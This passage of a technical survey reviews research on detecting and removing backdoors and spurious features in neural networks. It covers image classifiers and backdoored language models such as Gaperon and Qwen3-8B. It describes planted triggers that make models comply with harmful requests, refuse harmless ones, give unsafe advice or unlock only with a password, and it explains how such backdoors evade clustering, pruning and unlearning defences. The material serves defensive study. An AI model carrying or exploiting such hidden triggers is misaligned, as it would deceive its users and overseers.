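then some threshold on the distance from the overall average along *v* separates the groups almost completely. Fewer than a share ε of the clean examples lie beyond the threshold, and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned ones lie within it. At 5% poison the averages must be about 11σ apart, and at 0.1% about 77σ. This is a sufficient condition, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant. But the dependence on ε is real: the switch in the example happens at a squared distance of σ²/ε = 1/0.2 = 5. The rarer a trigger is, the further it must move the representation before this method can find it.

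In the experiments, the triggers shifted the hidden representations enough to make the poisoned images detectable. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class, each marked with a small coloured shape. In one experiment they labelled marked cars as cats. This raised the top singular value of the cat class from 1,017 to 1,884 but the second only from 892 to 1,031, so the poisoned images' effect lay mostly along one direction. After they removed the suspected images and retrained the network, the attack success rate was usually within about one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. In their least successful reported removal, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The signal was again too weak to detect in raw pixels.

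The method is still used, for example on models of program code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025). The defender has to guess an upper limit on the amount of poisoned data, and the method deletes examples from every class even if the data are clean.

### Why poisoned examples cluster

Yue, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense*, plotted the hidden representations of CIFAR-10 images under five attacks using t-SNE, which draws a two-dimensional map meant to keep near neighbours together. The poisoned images formed a separate cluster under every attack. Under the three dirty-label attacks, this cluster divided into ten smaller ones according to what the images actually showed, so the network had represented both the trigger and the object. Under the two clean-label attacks, it was a single dense group, since all the poisoned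 images came from one class. t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, so these maps are weaker evidence than detection rates.

The clusters of poisoned images depend on training with labels. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, trained networks on poisoned images both with and without labels. With labels, the poisoned images clustered together, but without them, each lay near clean images of the same kind of object. This held for a dirty-label and a clean-label attack. Training with labels rewards the network for linking the trigger to the target class, which draws the triggered images together.

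### Attacks and layers without clusters

If labels cause the clustering, the way an attacker assigns labels should affect it. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *FLARE*, using CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. They compared attacks that give every triggered image the same target label, the label of the next class in the list, or a random label. The table shows the share of poisoned images found by activation clustering and by their own method, FLARE. BadNets adds a small patch, Blend mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, and WaNet slightly warps it.

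| Trigger | Method | One target label | Next class | Random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Activation clustering | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| BadNets | FLARE | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blend | Activation clustering | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blend | FLARE | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| WaNet | Activation clustering | 90.4% | 0% | 0.3% |
| WaNet | FLARE | 98.1% | 95.8% | 80.5% |

Activation clustering also found none of the poison in a clean-label attack. It succeeded against BadNets with one target label, but it found nothing against the same attack on Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes.

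Hou and colleagues drew t-SNE maps of several layers to see where poisoned and clean images separated. With the patch trigger and next-class labels, the two groups were separate in early and middle layers but mixed in later ones, probably because the last layers sort the triggered images into all ten classes, where they join the clean images with the same label. With random labels, the early and middle layers also showed a separation. With the warping trigger and next-class labels, most layers showed no separation. A defence that examines only the last hidden layer, as activation clustering does, can therefore miss a cluster in another layer.

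FLARE rescales the maps of responses across the image from all the hidden layers so that they are comparable, takes the most unusual value from each map, and joins these values into one vector per image. It then compresses the vectors and divides the entire dataset into two clusters, ignoring the labels.

Clean images tend to form a separate cluster for each class, which interferes with this division. The last layers contribute most to that, so FLARE drops layers from the end of the network until the larger cluster holds together. To decide which cluster is poisoned, it gradually raises the density that a group of points needs to count as a cluster. If a cluster first appears at density λₛ and breaks up at λₑ, its stability is

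κ = λₑ − λₛ.

FLARE treats the more stable cluster as poisoned, because triggered images share the trigger's features and should stay together for longer.

FLARE found 95.8% of the warped images with next-class labels, although most single layers showed no visible separation, so the backdoor's trace can evidently be spread over many layers. FLARE also flagged almost no clean images in these tests, and only 0.01% of CIFAR-10 when there was no poison. It flagged 2.9% of clean Tiny-ImageNet images.

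These results depend on a stability threshold that determines when FLARE stops dropping layers. Hou and colleagues tested the threshold on five attacks and found that values between 0.01 and 0.03 worked. At 0.04, FLARE wrongly flagged 34% of the clean images under the clean-label attack. They also tested lower shares of poisoned data, down to 2%, but that is still far more than the handful of documents that can plant a backdoor in a large language model.

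*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) recounts how attackers who know that defences assume latent separability have defeated that assumption.

### Anti-backdoor learning

The second trace is the order in which the network learns. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and tracked the training loss, which is high when the network assigns a low probability to an example's label. In all nine, the average loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. In six, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. A fixed pattern that always goes with one label is easier to learn than the features that distinguish a cat from a dog.

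Li and colleagues found that the simplest defence, deleting the examples with the lowest loss after a few passes, does not work. The loss on poisoned images is low on average but not for every image, and some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. If the defender waits longer, many clean images also reach a low loss.

Their method, anti-backdoor learning, first widens the gap. For an example with loss ℓ, early training minimises

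sign(ℓ − γ)·ℓ, with γ = 0.5.

This is ordinary training while the loss is above 0.5, but below 0.5 the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the correct label a probability of about 61%, so its confidence on clean examples stays near that level. The loss on poisoned examples falls so fast that it drops below 0.5 anyway. The defender then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.

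By then the network has learned the backdoor and must unlearn it. In the second stage, training minimises the loss on the remaining examples minus the loss on the isolated ones,

E_remaining[ℓ] − E_isolated[ℓ],

which pushes the network away from the labels of the isolated examples. On CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 1% is 500 images. If 5,000 are poisoned, at least 4,500 of them stay in the training data. Unlearning can still work because all the poisoned images share a trigger and a target, so breaking the link for some of them weakens it for the rest. Li and colleagues report that isolating 1% was enough even when half the data were poisoned. Against ten attacks, their networks were almost as accurate as networks trained on clean data, with attack success close to chance.

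Later tests by Hou and colleagues were less favourable. On CIFAR-10, anti-backdoor learning lowered the success rate of the patch attack with one target label from 100% to 0.4%, but the blended-pattern attack still succeeded 79% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, it reduced the success rate of four one-target attacks to zero but also lowered clean accuracy by 14 to 28 points, probably because a harder dataset makes it more difficult to choose a threshold and an isolated set without harming performance on the clean task.

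A defender can also use the fact that the trigger is easy to learn without isolating any examples. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) does this by giving the network a separate shortcut branch to absorb the trigger.

### Decoupled training

Huang and colleagues' finding that labels cause the clusters suggests a way to prevent them, which is to keep the labels away from the part of the network that computes the features. Their decoupled training has three stages:

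1. Train the feature extractor, meaning everything before the final layers, by self-supervised learning, on pairs of altered images without labels.
2. Freeze the extractor and train the final layers on all the labelled examples, poisoned ones included. Keep the examples with the lowest loss as credible.
3. Fine-tune the whole network, using the labels of the credible examples only and treating the rest as unlabelled images.

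The first stage trains the extractor without labels, so it can't learn which label goes with the trigger, and the alterations also damage many triggers. The extractor therefore groups a triggered picture of a car labelled "cat" with the other cars. In the second stage, the final layers fit this picture poorly, as they would a mislabelled car, so its loss stays high. Huang and colleagues use a loss function designed for data with wrong labels, which widens the gap between poisoned and clean examples. The third stage is included partly because a network is less accurate on clean images when its features are learned without labels.

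Anti-backdoor learning treats the examples with the lowest losses as suspect because the features are free to adapt to the trigger, while decoupled training treats them as credible because the features are frozen. Neither rule would therefore work in the other's training procedure.

Clean-label poison is a problem for the second stage. A cat image that contains the trigger and is correctly labelled "cat" lies among the other cat images, so its loss should be low and the filter would probably keep it. The third stage then trains the whole network on that image, and the network could again learn the trigger. Protection therefore depends on the first stage's alterations and the clean features the network already has.

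### When the unwanted signal comes first

Early learning, like clustering, depends on how the attacker assigns labels. Hou and colleagues followed the patch and warping attacks through the first ten passes of training. With one target label, attack success quickly approached 100%. With next-class labels it stayed below the accuracy on clean images, and with random labels it was sometimes near zero. To predict the next class, a network has to recognise both the trigger and the object, so it can't learn the backdoor much before it learns the task. Anti-backdoor learning still cut the success of the next-class patch attack from 83% to 12%. Early learning of the trigger does not explain this drop.

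Natural spurious features often do come first. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a network on Waterbirds and regularly showed it the bird and the background of the training images separately. Its response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird. They also prove a condition for this in a simplified setting, where the network is so wide that training changes its internal features very little. Let βˢ and βᶜ be the strengths of the spurious and task-relevant features, and α the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. If

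βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ,

then early in training the expected margin has the right sign on examples where the two agree and the wrong sign where they disagree. The loss at that margin is below log 2, the loss of a coin flip, in the first group and above it in the second. At the 95% agreement in Waterbirds, the background has to be only 1.11 times as strong as the bird. At 60% agreement it would have to be five times as strong.

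Methods for natural spurious features give more weight to the examples with high early loss, rather than deleting the examples that the network learns first, which are most of the dataset. *Just Train Twice*, for example, trains a first network briefly and then gives more weight to the examples that network got wrong.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, show when that approach fails. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. One set of positions determines the label through a task-relevant function, and another set determines a spurious function that agrees with the label in, say, 90% of examples. They used two kinds of function:

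- A *parity* is the product of all its positions. Knowing some of the positions gives no clue to the product, so a network makes little visible progress until it has found them all.
- A *staircase* is the sign of *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + …, with zero counted as positive. The first position already helps, and each term makes the next one easier to learn.

When the spurious function was a parity of 4 positions and the task was a parity of 10, the network learned the spurious function first and the task much later. When the spurious function was a staircase of 7 positions and the task was a staircase of 14, it learned both at the same time. So a network can learn both together even when the spurious function is simpler. Both staircases have easy first steps, which may matter more than their total length. Qiu and colleagues argue that staircases are closer to real data, where simple features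 also help a network learn harder ones.

When the phases merged, two methods that rely on early training could no longer pick out the minority examples, where the spurious function and the label disagree. Qiu and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard score, which is the number of examples in both the predicted and the true group divided by the number in at least one of them. If each group has 100 examples and they share 60, the score is 60/140, or 0.43. On the staircase data and on a harder image dataset, the score never reached 0.5, and giving the selected examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy. In popular benchmarks, the spurious features are much simpler than the task, so good results on them overstate how widely these methods work.

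*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a theorem that explains the order in which a network learns features in one precise case. Each input has *d* coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is −*x*₁*x*₂, the XOR of the first two coordinates. The third coordinate equals the label except in a share *q* of the examples, and the other coordinates are noise. Gradient descent trains a network with one hidden layer on fresh random batches.

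The third coordinate predicts the label on its own, while *x*₁ and *x*₂ do so only together. Early in training, the weights on both signals can grow geometrically, but the spurious signal gets a head start about √*d* times larger, or 100 times larger with 10,000 coordinates. Once the network classifies by *x*₃, it gets most examples right, so those examples produce little error for it to learn XOR from.

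According to the theorem, after roughly as much training as XOR alone would take, accuracy approaches 100% on the examples where *x*₃ agrees with the label and 0% on the others. This holds as *d* grows, for a sufficiently wide network with small initial weights and large batches. The theorem also requires *q* to shrink faster than 1/log *d*, so the exceptions must become vanishingly rare. Only the proof that the shortcut keeps its lead needs this condition. The proof that the network learns the shortcut first also covers a constant *q*.

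With a constant *q*, the network may still learn the task later. In simulations with 100 coordinates and enough exceptions, some neurons picked up XOR around step 500, although the network did not forget the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse an idealised single neuron, in which the weight on XOR grows at the rate

*R* = 2*q*(1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/*q*)

once the shortcut has settled. At *q* = 0.1 this is about 0.40, and at *q* = 0.01 about 0.09, so the task takes more than four times as long to catch up.

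In the XOR model, as in Waterbirds, every example contains the shortcut, whereas only poisoned images contain a backdoor trigger. Li and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned images falls more slowly when there are fewer of them, so rare backdoors are harder to detect from early learning. Spectral signatures also need a larger distance between clean and poisoned representations when poisoned images are rare.

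## Whether a backdoor has components of its own

A defender who has found a backdoor can remove it cleanly only if the task doesn't need the components that carry it (premise 4 of the argument for separation). Experiments on image classifiers suggested that the task usually doesn't need them. In language models, researchers have since found backdoors that work partly through components the model also uses for ordinary text.

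### Orthogonality and linearity in image classifiers

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, proposed that most backdoors interfere little with the main task. They treated training as two tasks in sequence, the backdoor and then the main task, because networks usually learn a backdoor early.

Let θ₁ be the network's weights once it has learned the backdoor, and θ₂ its weights at the end of training. If the weights change little in between, the output on a triggered input *x* is approximately

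*f*(*x*, θ₂) ≈ *f*(*x*, θ₁) + ∇*f*(*x*, θ₁)·(θ₂ − θ₁),

where the gradient ∇*f* gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the output. Zhang and colleagues call the backdoor orthogonal to the main task if the last term is zero. Learning the main task then leaves the output on triggered inputs unchanged, so the backdoor survives. Orthogonality should also help a defender, who could undo the backdoor by changing the weights in directions that hardly affect the main task.

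They measure orthogonality as the angle between the average gradient of the loss on clean inputs and the average gradient on triggered inputs. In practice, they count about 70° as orthogonal, although exact orthogonality is 90°. The gradients are directions in the space of weights, so the angle does not measure whether two signals overlap in a hidden layer. Orthogonal gradients also do not imply separate components. If the gradients for two weights are (1, 1) for the main task and (1, −1) for the backdoor, they are orthogonal, yet both tasks depend on both weights.

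The other property, linearity, means that the part of the network responding to the trigger behaves like a linear function. Zhang and colleagues select the 3% of neurons that contribute most on triggered inputs and add random noise to the input of this subnetwork. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the change in each layer's output from the change in its input. The linearity score is the regression's R², the share of the variation it explains. High scores are plausible because a standard neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones on unchanged, and triggers tend to produce large positive inputs that a little noise does not push below zero.

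The study tested 12 defences against 14 attacks. The table gives the results of three defences against seven of the attacks on CIFAR-10. Before any defence was applied, each of these seven attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images rarely activate. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes the network to match the attention patterns of a cleaner copy. SEAM makes the network forget both the ordinary task and the backdoor task, then relearn the ordinary one.

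| Attack | Trigger | Angle | Linearity | Success after fine-pruning | After NAD | After SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 78.8° | 0.99 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Lira | Invisible noise | 72.8° | 1.00 | 60.4% | 100% | 2.0% |
| SIG | Striped pattern | 72.2° | 0.77 | 79.1% | 96.5% | 0.1% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 65.4° | 0.82 | 1.9% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Instagram | Photo filter | 62.4° | 0.82 | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
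| Reflection | Faint reflection | 61.0° | 0.88 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 27.0% |
| Composite | Combination of ordinary image content | 43.0° | 0.68 | 91.3% | 93.9% | 52.4% |

The two attacks with the smallest angles, Reflection and Composite, defeated all three defences, and activation clustering found none of their poisoned images. But the angle doesn't reliably predict whether an attack will defeat a defence. Lira and SIG count as orthogonal and still defeated two of the defences. The photo filter defeated none, although its angle is only 1.4° larger than Reflection's.

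Changing the angle while keeping the trigger the same gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained networks in which the patch worked only on images of one class, so the network had to recognise the class as well as the patch, and the backdoor depended on features of the main task. The angle fell from about 79° to between 47° and 50°, although linearity stayed at 0.95 or above. The backdoor still succeeded 7% to 50% of the time after fine-pruning and 12% to 43% after NAD, compared with about 1% for a patch that worked on every class. Both defences did worst on the network whose patch turned cats into frogs, which did not have the smallest angle.

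The evidence on linearity is thinner. A classifier that used networks' weights to distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones separated them perfectly for the patch, whose linearity was 0.99. For the warping trigger, whose linearity was 0.82, it did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.62. (AUC is the probability that a random backdoored network scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance.) The only other trigger in this test, a blended pattern, had the highest linearity, 1.00, but an AUC of only 0.84.

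According to Zhu and colleagues, a method that unlearns a backdoor should change the network along the direction of the backdoor task and at a right angle to that of the clean task. This is hard when the angle between the two tasks is small. They also point out that a low attack success rate after a defence doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. When they fine-tuned repaired networks for a few passes on data containing a small number of poisoned examples, attack success rose above 80% in most cases. Networks that had never had a backdoor resisted the same fine-tuning, so the repaired networks must have kept part of theirs.

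### Attention heads that triggers share with ordinary language

A more direct test is to identify the components that a trigger uses and check whether ordinary inputs use them too. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* on Gaperon, a family of language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters (1B, 8B and 24B). During pretraining, the models' developers planted a three-word Latin trigger that switches English text to French, and a similar one for German.

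The study looks at attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that bring information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. The 8B model has 1,024 of them. To find the heads that matter for a trigger, Lasnier and colleagues use activation patching:

1. Run the model on an English passage followed by a fake trigger, meaning Latin words that match the real trigger in length. Record the probability of *y*, the first token (word or word piece) of the passage's French continuation.
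2. Run it again, but replace one head's output with its average output on passages that contain the real trigger.
3. Compute the change in log probability,

Δ = log *p*(*y* | fake trigger, head replaced) − log *p*(*y* | fake trigger).

If replacing a head's output doubles the probability of the French token, Δ is log 2, or about 0.69. A large Δ means the head carries information that distinguishes the real trigger from the fake one.

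They then look for the heads that carry ordinary French. The model reads an English passage with no trigger, and they replace one head's output with its average output on French passages. For each language and model, they take the ten heads with the largest Δ in each test and measure the overlap with the Jaccard score. The scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. Two random sets of ten would be expected to score below 0.01. In the 8B model, the French trigger shared five heads with ordinary French, and the German trigger shared six with ordinary German.

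This baseline assumes that every head is equally likely to rank in the top ten. Any heads that strongly affect the next word whatever the task would appear in both sets, even if they had nothing to do with language. But the outputs of the shared heads make this explanation unlikely. For each model, Lasnier and colleagues took the head with the strongest overlap and compared its average output after the trigger with its average output on ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13. The similarity between French and German outputs was closer to zero. Mostly the same heads also responded to Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so the planted triggers did not create these language heads.

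Removing the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German continuations, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, it had no significant effect in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which probably gave the models several ways to produce French. In these larger models, the French trigger uses the shared heads but doesn't depend on them, so a defender could not remove the backdoor by removing those heads.

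Patching whole layers showed that information about the trigger forms in the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers, well before most of these heads. In the 8B model, the heads with the clearest overlap for French are in layers 27 and 30 of 32.

### The path of the French trigger

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced what happens between recognition and output for the French trigger in the 8B model. They measure *D*, the average score that the model gives to a set of French tokens minus the average for a set of English ones. They corrupt the trigger, restore one component's original activation, and compute the share of the lost difference that comes back:

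recovery = (*D*_restored − *D*_corrupted) / (*D*_triggered − *D*_corrupted).

The trigger's path has three stages. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather the trigger's nine tokens into the last position of the text, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The order of the trigger's three words matters little, since five of the six possible orders cause the switch to French at least 96% of the time and the full reversal does so 70% of the time. The order of the tokens matters much more. When Kulumba and colleagues scrambled all nine, only 12% of prompts led the model to favour French.

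From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays in the residual stream at that last position. Linear probes that can tell French from English sentences classify the position as English through most of the middle and later layers. But corrupting this position alone, at any tested layer, removes about 95% of the trigger's effect, so the signal must be there in a form the probes don't detect.

Kulumba and colleagues describe this form as orthogonal to the direction for ordinary French. But they also report that the French direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so there is no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The failure of the probes is the firmer finding, and it means that a defender who searched the middle layers for signs of French would not find this trigger.

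The last layer's feed-forward block (MLP), which processes each position separately, turns the signal into high scores for French tokens. It accounts for about 63% of the effect and handles signals from the trigger and from ordinary French the same way. Corrupting the last position stops the backdoor but can also make the output nonsensical, because that position carries everything else the model needs to continue the text.

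### Detectors and causal handles

Antoun and colleagues used SAEs to break this path into smaller features in the 1B and 8B models. A feature that is active on triggered prompts may simply represent French, so they compare three kinds of text:

- 5,000 English prompts followed by the trigger;
- 10,000 ordinary translation examples;
- 100,000 samples of pretraining text without triggers.

They score each feature by

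*F*₁ = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*),

where the recall *R* is the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active, and the precision *P* is the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts. One attention feature was active on 99.4% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 21.3%, so its *F*₁ was 0.35. A high *F*₁ makes a feature a detector.

Antoun and colleagues use two interventions to test whether features can also be used to control the backdoor. To suppress features, they replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, leave out up to ten of the highest-scoring features, and measure how much less often the trigger switches the language. They count the result only if the full reconstruction still allows the switch on at least half of the prompts, because a poor reconstruction could block the backdoor by itself. To amplify a feature, they add its direction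 to the activations on English prompts without the trigger.

The table shows the best results from several SAEs at layer 15 of the 8B model. "Suppressed" is the drop in the share of triggered prompts that the model continues in the target language. "Amplified" is the share of trigger-free prompts that it continues in that language.

| Activations | Best *F*₁ | French suppressed | French amplified | German suppressed | German amplified |
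|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% | 1 point | 0% |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% | 4 points | 0% |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 79 points | 89% | 92 points | 0% |

The residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output all contain features that detect the triggers perfectly or almost perfectly, but only features in the residual stream control the behaviour. The path that Kulumba and colleagues traced suggests why. By layer 15, earlier layers have already written the trigger's signal into the residual stream. The attention and MLP outputs contain only what layer 15 adds, so deleting a feature from them leaves the earlier signal in place.

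The German trigger features could be suppressed but not used to induce German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that German was too rare in the training data, at less than 1%, for one direction to produce it from an English prompt. But they also trained SAEs on text without any triggers, and a single residual feature from one of these made the model continue in German on 93% of prompts. This feature presumably represents German rather than the trigger. The model therefore has a direction that induces German, and it differs from the trigger features at layer 15. They could not test whether suppressing this feature disables the German trigger, because the SAE's reconstruction alone stopped the trigger from working.

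Near the output, features mostly reflect the language the model has already selected. At layer 31, the best feature for the French trigger was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19%. It mainly raised the scores of common French words. Amplifying it produced French at most 3% of the time, and suppressing it along with two similar features did not reduce the switch to French.

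The suppression results are limited evidence that the backdoor can be removed selectively. The strongest ones come from SAEs trained to have about one active feature per token, so leaving out the feature that responds to the trigger may delete most of what the reconstruction retains at that position. Antoun and colleagues also measured suppression only on triggered prompts. The model usually went back to English, but they did not test whether it could still write French on request, as it should if only the backdoor had been removed.

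The two triggers also share some features with each other. In the 8B model, 13 of the 27 layers that allowed a comparison had at least one feature that detected both triggers with an *F*₁ of 0.8 or more. The 1B model had no such layers.

### Features shared by different backdoors

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, found overlap between backdoors with very different effects. They planted seven backdoors in copies of the language model Qwen3-8B. Six came from fine-tuning and one from editing the weights directly. They ran the clean and the backdoored model on the same triggered prompts and used an existing SAE to compare their activations. For each feature *i*, they computed the average shift

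Δᵢ = E[*z*ᵢ(backdoored) − *z*ᵢ(clean)],

where *z*ᵢ is the feature's activation. They did this for three of the backdoors and kept the ten features with the largest shifts in each. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists.

Mahmoud and colleagues then suppressed each of the five on triggered prompts and amplified it on prompts without the trigger. The table gives the results for three of them, identified by their numbers in the SAE. The first figure in each cell is the reduction in attack success after suppression, and the second is how often amplification produced the attacker's behaviour, both in percent.

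| Backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Used to select the features* | | | |
| Complies with harmful requests | 98 / 58 | 89 / 2 | 98 / 44 |
| Gives a fixed threatening reply | 100 / 1 | 97 / 98 | 8 / 1 |
| Answers only with a password | 0 / 100 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 94 |
| *Not used to select the features* | | | |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0 / 1 | 100 / 39 | 44 / 11 |
| Gives unsafe advice when a country is named | 14 / 78 | 81 / 0 | 79 / 13 |
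| Misjudges sentiment, fine-tuned | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 96 / 76 |
| Misjudges sentiment, weights edited | 22 / 10 | 5 / 13 | 42 / 30 |

In the password case, the trigger restores normal answers, so amplifying a feature unlocks the model.

The features clearly affect backdoors that were not used to select them, but no single feature works on all of these backdoors. F25828 stops the refusal backdoor completely and has no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, while F33881 works much better on sentiment than on refusal. Testing five features on each backdoor also raises the chance that at least one will affect it. The results support overlapping sets of features better than they support one common mechanism.

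The five features transferred least well to the backdoor made by weight editing, where the best feature reduced attack success by 42% and the best amplification worked 30% of the time. The features also failed on a backdoor that the model had learned indirectly. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the model on examples that linked the year 2027 to content about Israel, and it then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions whenever the prompt mentioned that year. Only two features controlled this behaviour, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

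To find the features, a defender needs a clean reference model, a backdoored version of it and the trigger. A defender with a clean base model could plant a few backdoors in copies of it and look for the same features in a suspect model derived from that base. If someone planted the backdoor during pretraining, as in Gaperon, a clean version may not exist.

Mahmoud and colleagues also used the features to stop backdoors from forming, with a method called concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). While the model trains on data that may be poisoned, CAFT deletes the selected directions from its activations by orthogonal projection, so the model can't learn to connect a trigger to a response through them. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger or which examples contain it.

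On Qwen3-8B, CAFT lowered the success rate of the harmful-compliance backdoor from 95% to 3%, the fixed-reply backdoor from 100% to 0%, and the unsafe-advice backdoor from 89% to 2%. Refusal backdoors were harder to prevent. On the smaller of two Gemma 3 models, CAFT lowered the success rate of the unsafe-advice backdoor only from 32% to 29%.

Average scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were about the same after CAFT as after ordinary fine-tuning. The two larger Qwen3 models scored about 25% with either method, which is what random guessing gives on four-option questions, so the comparison is uninformative for them. The Gemma and Llama models scored well above chance, so their similar scores suggest that CAFT preserved general ability.

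### Whether the findings conflict

Zhang and colleagues describe backdoors that barely interfere with the main task, while Lasnier and colleagues conclude that triggers take over existing language components. Both can be right, because a trigger may have its own detector and still act through shared machinery. Suppose the last layer computes a score for French as

max(0, *ℓ* + *t*),

where *ℓ* is 1 if the preceding text calls for French and *t* is 1 if the trigger is present. Deleting this unit stops the backdoor, but it also stops the model from writing French. Setting *t* to zero in an earlier layer stops only the backdoor.

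Premise 4 can therefore hold even if the backdoor shares most of its components with the task, as long as the trigger's whole effect passes at some stage through a component that the task does not need. In an image classifier, too, a backdoor has to share the output for its target class with ordinary images of that class. The angle that Zhang and colleagues measure is an average over all the weights, so it can be large even if the backdoor and the task share the last step.

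The French trigger seems to fit this picture. The model recognises it early, carries the signal in a form that language probes miss, and produces French through the same final MLP it normally uses. The residual features at layer 15 are good candidates for *t*. The overlap in attention heads doesn't rule this out, because one head can carry *ℓ* and *t* along different directions. But the evidence comes from one research group's study of two triggers in one family of models. Lasnier and colleagues also leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

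A backdoor is harder to separate from the task when it works on only one class or when its trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, because its detector has to use features that the task also needs. The network might still combine these features into a component that only the backdoor uses, but pruning and unlearning work poorly on such backdoors, which suggests that the component is at least hard to isolate.

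Mahmoud and colleagues found features that many backdoors share, but ordinary behaviour may depend on these features too. The researchers suggest that the features act as a general switch between modes of behaviour, and that refusal backdoors are hard to suppress because they overlap with legitimate refusals. If so, premise 4 fails for these features, however well suppressing them works against attacks.

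To show that the features are specific to backdoors, the study would first have to rule out that they reflect fine-tuning in general. One could fine-tune the clean model on harmless data with the same settings and check whether the same five features shift. This matters because the six fine-tuned backdoors share a training method, and the features transfer worst to the one backdoor made in another way. One could also subtract the shift that occurs without the trigger:

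*S*ᵢ = Δᵢ(with trigger) − Δᵢ(same prompts without trigger).

If fine-tuning raises a feature by the same amount on all prompts, *S*ᵢ is zero. Mahmoud and colleagues report that classifiers using SAE features can partly tell triggered prompts from clean ones. When they trained the classifiers on the harmful-compliance backdoor and tested them on other backdoors, the average AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. So the trigger affects these features somewhat, but the AUCs don't show how much of the original shift it explains.

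The interventions also need controls, such as amplifying random features equally strongly. In one of the study's comparisons, Mahmoud and colleagues built a direction from yes-or-no questions about safe behaviour, like the probe that Barez and colleagues describe. Amplifying it produced the attacker's answer on 100% of clean prompts for both sentiment backdoors, more than any of the five features did, but suppressing it hardly weakened either backdoor. Inducing a behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a direction belongs to the backdoor. The most direct test would be to suppress the five features in the clean model and measure whether it still follows instructions, judges sentiment and refuses harmful requests as well as before.

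## Removing a signal that is correlated with the task

Deleting an unwanted signal may hurt performance on the task, even if the defender knows which signal to delete and where the network carries it (premise 5 of the argument for separation). If 95% of waterbirds appear on water, a representation that contains no information about the background can't contain much about the bird. How much task information remains depends on how strictly one defines erasure.

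### Linear erasure

Let *X* be the hidden representation, *Y* the task label and *Z* the unwanted property. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, count *Z* as linearly erased if no linear probe predicts it with a lower loss than a constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. They prove that two simpler conditions are each equivalent to it:

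- *X* has the same average for every value of *Z*;
- every coordinate of *X* has zero covariance with *Z*.

Replacing every example with the average of its class can only lower a linear probe's mean loss, because the loss is convex. If all the class averages are the same, the probe then gives the same output for every example, so it can't beat a constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, moving the probe's weights from zero towards the difference can lower its logistic loss.

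Linear erasure is defined by a classifier's loss rather than its accuracy. In the XOR example, triggered and untriggered inputs have the same average, so the trigger counts as linearly erased even though a line can classify three of the four points correctly.

For a property with two values, let *s* be the vector of covariances between *X* and *Z*. A linear map erases *Z* exactly when it sends *s* to zero. Many maps do this, and LEACE is the one that changes the representation least in mean squared distance:

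*r*(*x*) = *x* − *s* · (*w*·(*x* − *x̄*)) / (*w*·*s*), with *w* = Σ⁻¹*s*.

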